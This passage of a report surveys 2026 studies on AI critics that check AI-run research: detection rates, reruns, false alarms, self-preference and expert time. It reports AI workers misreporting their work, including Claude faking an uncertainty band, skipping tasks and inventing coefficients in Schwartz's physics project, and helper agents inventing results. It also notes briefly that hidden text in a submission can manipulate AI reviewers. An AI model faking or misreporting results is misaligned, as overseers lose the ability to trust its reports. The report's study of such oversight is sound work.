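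Two cheaper auditors, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna, came close to the larger model on DiscoveryAgent's trace but fell further behind on the other two traces. A tidy record therefore seems to matter most when a laboratory uses a cheaper critic.

Queen and colleagues were testing their own system, and the three traces differ in more than how tidy they are. They stress that the scores measure how well an auditor finds errors in a trace, not whether the science is right. Still, the fall from 0.965 to 0.268 is too large for the choice of claims to explain, and the team found that human reviewers also caught more planted errors when they could question an audit agent.

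### Reading the code and running it

Some silent errors are visible to anyone who reads the code closely. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of time-series analyses. The AI reviewers found data loaded in reverse order, trading data treated as having 365 days a year when markets open on about 252, and parameter values in the text that differed from those in the code. They also found the main algorithm accidentally run on simulated data, which made the reported measure of fit meaningless. The human reviewers raised none of these problems.

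Running a study's code gives an AI critic evidence that reading can't supply. From August 19 to November 12, 2026, AI agents from 35 laboratories published 936 computational studies, with their code and data, on the research platform alphaXiv. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that one laboratory started a journal whose AI reviewers read the code and re-ran the experiments. Times Higher Education quotes the organisers' finding that executing code and data "caught flaws missed by text-only AI review". Agents that evaluated only the text frequently overlooked errors in the code.

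Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that when important criticisms were tested by re-running the code and comparing the data, the main conclusion was overturned in 77 of 156 cases. The article doesn't make clear whether the overturned conclusion was the study's or the critic's, so the figure could mean that about half of the disputed findings were wrong or that about half of the serious objections were. A laboratory would want the rerun in either case.

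The same trial led to the claim that agents do more rigorous research than humans. Two AI judges gave 202 of the agents' papers an average of 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for comparable human preprints. The organisers refer to "text-based LLM ratings" of novelty and significance. If the judges also scored rigour from the text, these figures have the same weakness as ResearchArena's manuscript-only scores.

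A successful rerun is not enough either. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked 96 repositories from an automated machine-learning research system, each with a report, code and results. They confirmed by hand that 28 had at least one fault visible in the code. The most common faults were an algorithm that differed substantially from the one in the report (10 repositories) and test data or labels that had leaked into development (7).

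The reported numbers could be reproduced for 33 of the 96 repositories: 8 of the 28 with such a fault (29%) and 25 of the 68 without one (37%). Reproducing a number is therefore weak evidence that the code used the method in the report. In one repository, the report credited a better estimate of treatment effects to one statistical technique, but the code used a different one. The code ran without trouble, so a critic that only compared numbers could have missed the mismatch.

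### Opening the right file and missing the bug

Shen and colleagues built a critic called ReAgent, which lists each claim in the report, finds the code that should support it, and then runs the relevant experiments. They compared its reading stage with Codex, which had the same files and task, and with Static-Audit, which adapts an auditing method that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah designed for a somewhat different set of faults. All three critics ran on GPT-5.4. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

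| Critic | Faulty repositories found (of 28) | False alarms (of 68) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

A critic that flagged all 96 repositories without opening any would have an F1 of 0.45. Static-Audit did almost exactly that, and Codex scored lower. ReAgent did better with the same model, probably because it had to tie each claim to a specific piece of code before judging it, but about two in five of its alarms were still false.

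A much larger benchmark shows where AI critics miss errors. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that a human later confirmed. The critics could inspect and run the whole project, but nobody told them there was a bug.

Across six leading models, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2% and identified the bug in 56.2%. Very few of the failures came from not opening the file. In about 15% of runs, the agents opened it but did not comment on it, and in 24% they commented only on other issues. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in 75% of runs.

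The agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often (9.7%), and this was occasionally decisive. When reviewing a video-download tool, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program on some of them, and found that only two of the nine livestream pages it tested gave a usable result. But Opus 5 also worked about twice as long as GPT-5.6-Sol, so its lead may come as much from working longer as from running code.

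The agents also trusted what the code's author had written. In one task, a comment and the change description both described the intended behaviour, which the code did not implement, and every model endorsed the faulty line. In another, Opus 5 judged the rest of the file against the faulty line. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a single misleading document changed research agents' conclusions in about half of the cases tested, and that hidden text in a submission can manipulate a review. Giving a critic more material helps only if the critic treats the worker's explanations as claims to check.

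Yang and colleagues found that telling agents to explore more widely raised bug detection by up to 5.8 percentage points and cost by 10%. Using several agents raised detection by up to 4.7 points at more than five times the cost. The instructions to explore did little for Opus 5, perhaps because it already explores more by default. Agents also missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. Giving the critic one stage of a study at a time, starting with data preparation, should therefore work better than giving it the finished project.

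These results come from ordinary software, where a bug usually makes a program misbehave. Detection may well be lower for silent errors in research code. The benchmark also measures only whether an agent found the known bug, not whether it raised false alarms.

### When the code matches the claim

A study can be wrong even if a critic confirms that every number comes from the log, that the code implements the stated method and that a rerun gives the same answer. Shen and colleagues, writing about ReAgent, say that a fully consistent repository can still rest on flawed assumptions or a bad experimental design. The river study's first regression, which left out altitude, was an example.

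*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents reviewing 72 student research projects reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

Some of the missing context can go into the folder. Yang and colleagues also tested agents on private industrial code, where bug detection fell by up to 25.5 percentage points. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and finding many of the others required knowledge of the project. The ecologist's critic also lacked context. With a map of the sites, it might have asked whether the shaded ones were higher up. But only someone who had visited the streams could have known which other differences between them matter.

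### What to hand over and what to rerun

The critic should receive:

- the question, plan and definitions that the expert approved, with any later changes, so that it can look for planned work that never happened
- the draft, with a link from each number to the file that produced it
- the exact version of the code behind the results, with its settings and random seeds
- the raw data as well as the cleaned data, and the script that turns one into the other
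- the log of every run, including those that failed or that the worker abandoned
- any trained model or other large file that a rerun needs
- background that the expert knows and the files lack, such as a site map or the quirks of an instrument.

Large files should be checked before the handover. Shen and colleagues had to exclude 92 of their initial 188 repositories, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. In another repository, the file that should have held a trained model was a web page saved under the wrong name.

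The critic should work on a read-only copy of this material and run code in a separate workspace, so that it can't alter the evidence. It should not have access to the reserved test data, because its findings go back to the worker, and a comment such as "the model is too warm at the upland sites" would reveal part of the answer.

The critic should start with the quickest reruns. It can recompute each headline number from the saved results and count the rows at every step, which would reveal the 52 sites in seconds. It can then run the cleaning script on the raw data and compare the output with the cleaned file. Next, it can rerun the full path from raw data to the main result, using several random seeds if the result depends on chance. If the draft credits a particular component, the critic should also rerun the analysis with that component switched off. If the result stays the same, the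 component may never have been connected.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a reviewer from another model family always reruns the study from its records before the worker revises the paper. All five reported runs ended in a revised paper that others can recompute, and the local computation ran on a laptop. For studies of that size, computing cost is a poor reason to skip the full rerun.

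Larger studies may allow only a partial rerun, and then the critic has to report exactly what it ran. Codex once replaced an expensive evaluation with a simplified version and wrongly concluded that an improvement could not be verified, while ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got the reported value. ReAgent may correct a file path or a software setting but may not change the method. It also distinguishes between a result that doesn't match the paper and a run that was blocked. One repository contained a web page in place of a model, so ReAgent could run only the final evaluation, which gave 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. It recorded the claim as blocked because nobody could tell without the model whether the reported number was wrong.

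## Choosing the critic model and weighing its verdict

Two critics with the same files can return very different findings, so the choice of model matters as well as what it gets to inspect. *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, an October 2026 medRxiv preprint, reports a study led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. According to Geekweek, his team gave 15 general-purpose models reports of clinical trials with planted errors. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, and the weakest found more than half. Human reviewers of the same papers had found 27%.

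### Planted errors in clinical trials

The 27% figure for human reviewers comes from *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method, such as a biased procedure for assigning patients to treatments. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%, so the 27% presumably includes the minor errors. Training the reviewers made little difference.

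Models might have memorised these old papers, so Rust's team added 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training ended. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports that this second set contained the same 14 types of error. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the reviews blind against a fixed answer key. Opus 5.5, without internet access, scored 99% on the new trials. Two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored 94% and 86%. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

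Both judges come from the same company as the winner. The answer key limits favouritism, but a judge still has to decide whether a vaguely worded comment matches a planted error.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers the comparison with humans somewhat unfair, because a model doesn't stop looking. Nobody had asked the BMJ reviewers to list every error, and a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop there. But early stopping can't explain all the misses. Reviewers who did not reject a paper had less reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who rejected it. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who rejected the paper. The comparison also favours the models because they had newer guidelines for trials, some of which were not yet in common use in 2008.

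The errors were of standard types, which matters more to someone choosing a critic. Clinical trials follow strict rules, and a model that has learned the rules can check a report against them one by one. In research without such rules, a critic has less to check a report against.

### How much recall depends on the model and the request

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly everything in the first version, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information a reader would need, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. On the final version, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30.

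Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They misquoted cited papers, changed numbers, broke equations or made the abstract contradict the text. Each model reviewed the preprints with two different prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table shows the percentage of errors found.

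| Critic | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |

With the one-sentence request, the three models differ by about 50 percentage points. Detailed instructions help the weaker models most. These instructions may help less outside this benchmark, because they come from the team's own reviewing system, Skepthical, whose four modules cover the same four error types the team planted.

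Claude Code could run programs and fetch papers, but with the one-sentence request it found fewer errors than the same model without tools, and in the astrophysics runs it wrote no code. With the detailed instructions it wrote 21 scripts and found 91% of the numerical errors, but it still never fetched a cited paper. Skepthical has to fetch cited papers, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature. If a check is essential, the workflow should force the critic to do it.

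How many errors a critic finds also depends on what it is asked to produce. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 29 real errors, all faulty equations or proofs, from 26 papers that later needed a correction or retraction. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them in a single call that requested a detailed error report. When asked only for a referee report, the same model had found 2% of Zubeldia's planted mathematical errors in astrophysics and 11% in machine learning. The detailed instructions raised those rates to 45% and 62%. The two sets of errors differ, so results on them are not strictly comparable.

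In *ProReviewer* (2026), four systems built on open models wrote general reviews of 115 papers that each contained one planted error. Only 15% to 27% of the reviews listed the error as a weakness. Some errors that ProReviewer identified in its working log were missing from its final review, so a supervisor should ask the critic for every suspected error as well as a verdict.

The product built around a model can also change its verdict. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that verdicts on identical excerpts differed between products and interfaces. A laboratory should test the exact set-up it plans to use, because a published score for the underlying model may not carry over.

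### What false alarms cost

In Rust's study, the models also reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted an error. Geekweek does not specify whether a case is a whole paper or one of the 14 possible errors in it. If it is one possible error, the models would report two to four flaws per unaltered paper. Some of these flaws may be real, since published trials have weaknesses. The models' most common objection to unaltered papers, including some from leading medical journals, was that the results did not sufficiently support the conclusions.

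In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker on GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published machine-learning papers, 500 of them from the NeurIPS conference. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them, so readers can learn almost nothing about a paper from the fact that it was flagged. The researchers then checked all 316 flags in 60 papers by hand. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%, and judged 86 of those substantive, meaning that the error could change a result or mislead a reader.

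Suppose an expert needs ten minutes to check each flag:

| Outcome | Flags | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive error | 86 | 14 hours |
| Minor error | 177 | 30 hours |
| False alarm | 53 | 9 hours |
| Total | 316 | 53 hours |

The expert spends about 37 minutes for every substantive error. Minor errors take more than three times as long as false alarms, so a critic can have high precision and still waste a lot of the expert's time. Sorting the flags by importance helps, but the checker marked only 62 of the 86 substantive errors as substantive, so an expert who read only the flags marked that way would miss the other 24. Typical papers would yield fewer substantive errors for the expert's time, because the team chose 60 papers in which the checker had already marked something as substantive.

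Precision also falls as the work improves. For example, a critic might find 90% of wrong statements and wrongly flag 5% of correct ones. In a draft with 200 statements, 40 of them wrong, it would raise 36 correct flags and 8 false alarms, a precision of 0.82. If corrections left only 4 wrong statements, the same critic would raise about 4 correct flags and 10 false alarms, and its precision would drop to 0.27.

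Something like this may have happened with radiology reports. In tests by Shen (2026), DeepSeek-R1 detected 95% of the errors in one dataset. In real use it found 117 true errors, but only 56.5% of its flags were correct, which implies about 90 false alarms. Errors are probably rarer in everyday reports than in a test set.

A critic that comments more will usually catch more errors, but the expert has to read more comments for each additional error. In Litvak's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments on the ten papers and caught 52 planted errors, while GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71. The expert would have to read 285 more comments to find 19 more planted errors, or 15 comments for each. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right, and some may have pointed to real errors in the original papers.

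False alarms are more common among mathematical flags than general ones. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their critics on clean copies of the papers, and for most systems fewer than 10% of flags were clearly false. But among mathematical flags from the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. An expert can therefore act fairly quickly on a reported contradiction between abstract and text, but a reported algebra mistake first needs a derivation or a computer-algebra check. These false-alarm rates are probably too low, because the count leaves out vague and ambiguous flags. The count also favours Skepthical, because its own mathematics module decided which mathematical flags were false.

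Experts in other fields have noticed the same tendency to exaggerate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, mostly because they did not know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material in long papers or inflated minor issues. Their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported, and on a combined measure GPT-5.2 beat the best human, 60.0% to 48.2%. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while humans averaged about nine, so the limit may have helped the models by forcing them to select. A supervisor short of time could similarly limit minor findings, but not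 suspected errors that would change the result.

### Shared misses and self-preference

If the worker and the critic are the same model, the critic may lack the knowledge needed to see the worker's mistake. The critic may also favour the worker's output because it resembles the critic's own, a bias called self-preference. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and reported that they preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). In the river study, a critic with this bias might recommend undoing the ecologist's corrections.

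A fresh session removes the hours of reasoning in favour of one approach from the critic's context, unless someone includes them in the handover, but the model's knowledge and tastes stay the same. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, the repeats found no additional errors. He did not vary the settings that control randomness, so more varied runs might have done slightly better.

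A model from another company adds more, though less than its separate score suggests. In Litvak's benchmark, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google missed 29, 40 and 58 of the 100 errors. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same error about 7 times in 100 (0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 ≈ 0.07). Litvak also tested six other configurations of these companies' models. If the misses of all nine were independent, the expected number of errors missed by every one would be 0.05. The actual number was nine, far fewer than the 29 missed by the best single model but slightly more than the three best models would have missed together if their misses were independent.

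Adding the two commercial review tools reduced the shared misses from nine to seven. One of them, Refine.ink, caught only 57 errors on its own, but it found more of the errors GPT-5.5 had missed than any other system did. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5. That is expensive for a routine check but may be reasonable before publication.

All seven remaining errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out selective reporting, yet no system flagged this. Queen and colleagues' auditor likewise never caught the deletion of the warning about validation data. A critic given a list of what a complete report must contain could check for some of these omissions.

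Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper raised similar criticisms 21.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for two humans, even though the three AI models came from three different companies. Some of that overlap is good, because competent critics should agree on obvious faults. Editors also tend to choose human reviewers with different expertise, whereas the AI reviewers all had the same instructions. Still, a panel of three models offers fewer separate viewpoints than a panel of three people. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, which is an argument for using both kinds of reviewer.

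A different company's model is a poor choice if it is much weaker. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro for variety would have lowered recall by 24 to 53 points in Zubeldia and colleagues' tests. Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 alone, with a shorter version of the detailed instructions, found 68.9% and 76.1%, so Skepthical's added complexity gained almost nothing overall. It makes sense to start with the strongest available critic in a fresh session, then add the strongest one from another company, and keep their findings separate until both have finished.

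These benchmarks used papers written by people, so they do not measure how much recall a model loses when checking its own work. With the one-sentence request, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11% of the errors it had itself planted in the machine-learning papers and 12% of the errors Claude Sonnet 4.6 had planted in the astrophysics papers. This suggests, indirectly, that having written the errors made little difference, but a deliberate edit is different from a mistake that follows from a model's own false assumptions.

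Switching to a different critic model does not remove an error that runs through the whole literature, or one that follows from a false statement in the files every critic receives. Different models can also fail at the same difficult step, as when three of them missed the same terms in a physics calculation. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a second model's opinion is most useful when it differs from the first.

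### Checklists redirect the critic

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* compared four critics that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They reviewed 72 student projects that fitted models of hidden processes, such as the spread of an infection, to noisy data, and they could read and run the projects' code. One critic had no specialist guidance. The other three had a 13-item checklist based on expert advice for this kind of analysis, and one of these also had notes from the students' course.

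The checklist helped critics find the faults it covered. In one semester, in about 13 of 16 projects, the critic with the course notes objected that the students had not compared their model with a simpler statistical one, an objection the unguided critic never raised. Critics with the checklist were also better at noticing invalid confidence intervals and searches that started from too few values.

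But they missed a plain bug. One group of students tested whether adding immigration improved their epidemic model. Their code defined the new version but never rebuilt the model, so the runs labelled "with immigration" almost certainly used the old one, which invalidated the comparison. Only the unguided critic noticed, and the researchers confirmed the bug by reading the code.

Overall, the unguided critic raised 32.3% of the issues that human reviewers had found, and the guided critics raised 32.5% to 36.3%, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The checklist changed which problems the critics found without clearly increasing how many of the human reviewers' issues they raised. Part of the trade-off may come from the study's limit of 15 points per review, since a critic that uses several on the checklist has fewer left for bugs.

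This seems to conflict with the large gains from detailed instructions in Zubeldia and colleagues' study, but those instructions covered every type of error in the test, while the 13-item checklist concentrated on statistical inference. A supervisor should run the critic at least twice, first with a general request to find anything wrong and then in a fresh session with the checklist. If there is time for only one run, the supervisor should keep the checklist short and also ask for a line-by-line comparison of code and method.

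Guidance can also make a critic's diagnosis more precise. In another epidemic model, people who lost their immunity returned to the susceptible group, but the code did not remove them from the recovered group, so the total population grew. The critic with the course notes, which include a rule that the groups must add up to the population, caught this error, as did the unguided critic. A third critic proposed a wrong correction.

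A critic can correctly identify a mistake and still suggest a wrong fix. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, the checker proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it had identified. The worker should test a suggested fix like any other change to the code.

### Trying out a critic

Before relying on a critic, a laboratory can test it on the kind of work the laboratory does. The test needs a finished study that an expert knows well, with its files, and a list of errors to plant. Besides wrong numbers in the text, the list should include a few deletions and some silent errors in the code. Zubeldia and colleagues spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper so that no copy had unrealistically many, and kept a clean copy for counting false alarms. An expert has to review the flags on the clean copy, because some will point to real errors that nobody had noticed.

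A small trial gives only a rough estimate of a critic's recall. If the critic finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 46% to 88%. If it finds 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%. Twenty errors are too few to choose between two good critics, but enough to reject one that finds almost nothing, like the two small open models in Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, which found fewer than 3%.

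A supervisor should record the results separately for each type of error. A critic that finds nine out of ten wrong numbers but only one out of ten missing controls has an average recall of 50%, which is far from its recall on either type. The supervisor should repeat the trial whenever the model version or the instructions change.

### When the critic approves the work

A flag gives an expert something to check, but an approval gives no such lead, and its value depends heavily on how often the worker is right to begin with. In Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), for example, the agent Aletheia attempted 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Its verifier, built on the same Gemini model, checked each answer in ordinary mathematical language and passed answers to 212 of the problems.

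Mathematicians then graded the answers and could reach a clear verdict on 200:

| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but beside the point | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 answers in the middle row were valid proofs, but they answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one that came from reading the problem loosely. Some of the 13 good answers were already in the literature.

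The verifier was still useful. It reduced the experts' reading from 700 problems to 212. If Aletheia produced a wrong answer to each of the other 488, the verifier rejected 488 of 625 wrong answers, or 78%. But the problems were so hard that wrong answers greatly outnumbered right ones, and even the 22% of wrong answers that the verifier approved outnumbered the correct proofs. On easier problems, where the worker is usually right, the same verifier's approvals would be much more reliable.

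A formal proof checker would have rejected the 137 wrong proofs if the agent had written them in Lean, but catching the other 50 failures takes someone who knows what Erdős meant.

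## Where the human expert's time is needed

Aletheia's graders were mathematicians who knew the field, and few laboratories can spare many such people. These experts should spend their time on errors that neither a test nor a critic would find. One physics project helps show what those errors are, because its expert checked everything and described what he found.

### A physics paper in two weeks

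Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. Anthropic published his account in March 2026. Schwartz chose the kind of problem he gives second-year graduate students, with established methods and a clear goal, and he was confident that he could solve it himself. He restricted himself to text prompts, so he never edited a file or pasted in his own calculations.

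Colliding electrons and positrons produce a spray of particles, whose shape physicists describe with a number called the C-parameter. The usual approximations fail at one point in its distribution, the Sudakov shoulder, and the aim was to correct the prediction there.

Claude worked from a plan of 102 tasks that it had drawn up with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. After three days it had finished 65 of them and written a 20-page draft with equations and plots. The draft looked professional, but Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors behind the mismatch.

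One plot had a faked uncertainty band. Schwartz had asked for a band that combined three sources of uncertainty (hard, jet and soft). Claude left out the hard variations because it considered them too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked as a physicist would hope, but the band no longer showed how uncertain the prediction was.

The central formula was wrong too. It splits the prediction into separate parts for the high-energy collision, the jets and the low-energy radiation, and every later result in the paper depended on it. Claude had copied something from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not immediately notice the problem. He spent hours confirming it, then told Claude in two sentences that its collinear sector was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles.

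Claude also didn't know which checks to run, so Schwartz had to name the standard ones. For example, the calculation introduces an arbitrary energy scale, and the final prediction must not depend on it. The new formula must also reproduce the known results of simpler calculations when expanded in powers of the force's strength. Each check exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude needed about five minutes per check, whereas a student who didn't know the method might have taken two weeks.

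Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations before he did. He treated agreement among all three models as a good sign, but still found terms that all three had missed. For instance, none of the models could get rid of a leftover log(4π), a constant that the standard way of removing infinities from such calculations also removes.

| Error | Who or what exposed it |
|---|---|
| Claude skipped 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage | Schwartz |
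| Formulas in the draft differed from Claude's own notes | Claude, when told to compare them file by file |
| The uncertainty band left out one source, and Claude had smoothed the curve | Schwartz |
| The central formula did not fit the system | Schwartz, after hours of work |
| A "verification" document contained invented coefficients | Schwartz |
| Equations and code contained bugs | Standard checks that Schwartz named and Claude ran |
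| Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms | Schwartz |

Schwartz writes that GPT and Claude caught each other's errors but gives no examples, so the table probably understates what the other models contributed. GPT also solved the hardest integral, and Claude then used the solution.

Much of this work didn't need a physics professor. Schwartz had specified three sources of uncertainty and Claude had used only two, which a critic should notice if it compares the instructions with the code. Counting the tasks would have revealed that some were skipped. An expert had to name the standard checks, but the next project could reuse them from a written list.

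A critic might not have caught the wrong formula, because the draft, the notes and the code could all have agreed with it. Schwartz had to know that this system needed a different jet function, and once he said so, Claude could do the rest. In CLAX-PT, too, a physicist ended a long run of failed sessions by identifying the missing physics.

Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and Lee and colleagues found that some newer agents misreport their work far less often. An expert today might therefore spend less time dealing with faked plots. Honest reporting would not have fixed the central formula, though, because Claude's error there appears to have been unintentional.

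### Good engineering, rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

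One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to design an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web.

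The graders clearly rejected both papers, giving the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The researchers found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented its experiments. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

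A rerun would therefore have reproduced the numbers. Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures from the logs, most of them in decisions that a rerun doesn't check.

The agents had poor judgment about what makes a result publishable. In the alarm study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Even if every experiment was correct, together they didn't support that conclusion. In the personality study, the agent picked five traits by hand and trained on small datasets with little justification for their size or coverage.

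The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. In about fifteen rounds of review, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed a better experiment. A critic that compares claims with evidence would score each revision as an improvement, even as the paper became less interesting.

Neither agent abandoned a failing approach and started again. The agent in the alarm study tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that what it had failed to build could not exist.

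The agents managed their resources badly, too. Both spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. They also drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and the personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

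Fixed code should handle the two failures that a script can catch by counting pages and hours. A script can't judge whether a dataset is too narrow for the question or whether an idea deserves another 50 hours, so those decisions need a human expert.

AI critics noticed many of the deeper problems. In its last self-review, the agent in the personality study objected that the traits were hand-picked, which was also one of the human grader's main objections. But the agents gave such problems similar weight to the many minor ones listed with them. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on that verdict. An expert can save time by starting from the critics' list and marking the two or three fatal objections.

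The team repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. This agent overspent instead, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. However, it found and used a dataset with real changes over time or place, rather than relying almost entirely on artificial ones.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the questions themselves, which may have made them less open to other approaches. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, remarked in passing that it missed the point of his own team's paper. The agents had to submit a paper rather than report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews so that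 others can judge them.

### A physicist working with the agent

A shadow evaluation brings in the expert at the end. Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIDER-BENCH*, also measured what an agent could do with a physicist beside it. They took ten tasks from four searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. In each one, the agent has to simulate collisions and predict how many events the search would count in each range of a measured quantity. The error is:

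d = √[Σ(predicted − reference)² / Σ(reference)²]

A physicist working with Claude Opus 4.7 completed all ten tasks. The worst error in those supervised runs, d = 0.33, became the pass mark. An agent whose counts were all 33% too high would have that error. Agents working alone had three attempts at each task and 2.5 hours per attempt, but none reliably met this lenient standard.

The agents were better at the shape of the distribution than at the total number of events. The total depends on the size of the dataset, how often collisions produce the particle, how often it decays in the relevant way, and what share of the simulated events passes the selection. If an agent looks up the production rate for the wrong particle mass, every count changes by the same factor and the curve keeps its shape. An AI judge read the traces to check whether the numbers came from a real simulation. The strongest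 models passed this check almost every time, including when their totals were wrong.

In the supervised runs, Claude wrote most of the code. The physicist chose the next step, checked whether results were physically plausible, and decided on definitions, production rates and normalisation. The physicist also judged whether a discrepancy came from the simplified detector simulation or from a bug.

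This comparison favours the physicist because counts from the supervised runs were checked against reference values that the autonomous agents could not see, so some of the gap may come from knowing the answer. The list of interventions is more useful to a supervisor than the size of the gap because it shows which decisions the physicist would not leave to Claude.

### People miss errors too

Experts often miss errors when they check papers. The BMJ's reviewers found only about a third of the major errors planted in their test papers. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help improves experts' checking.

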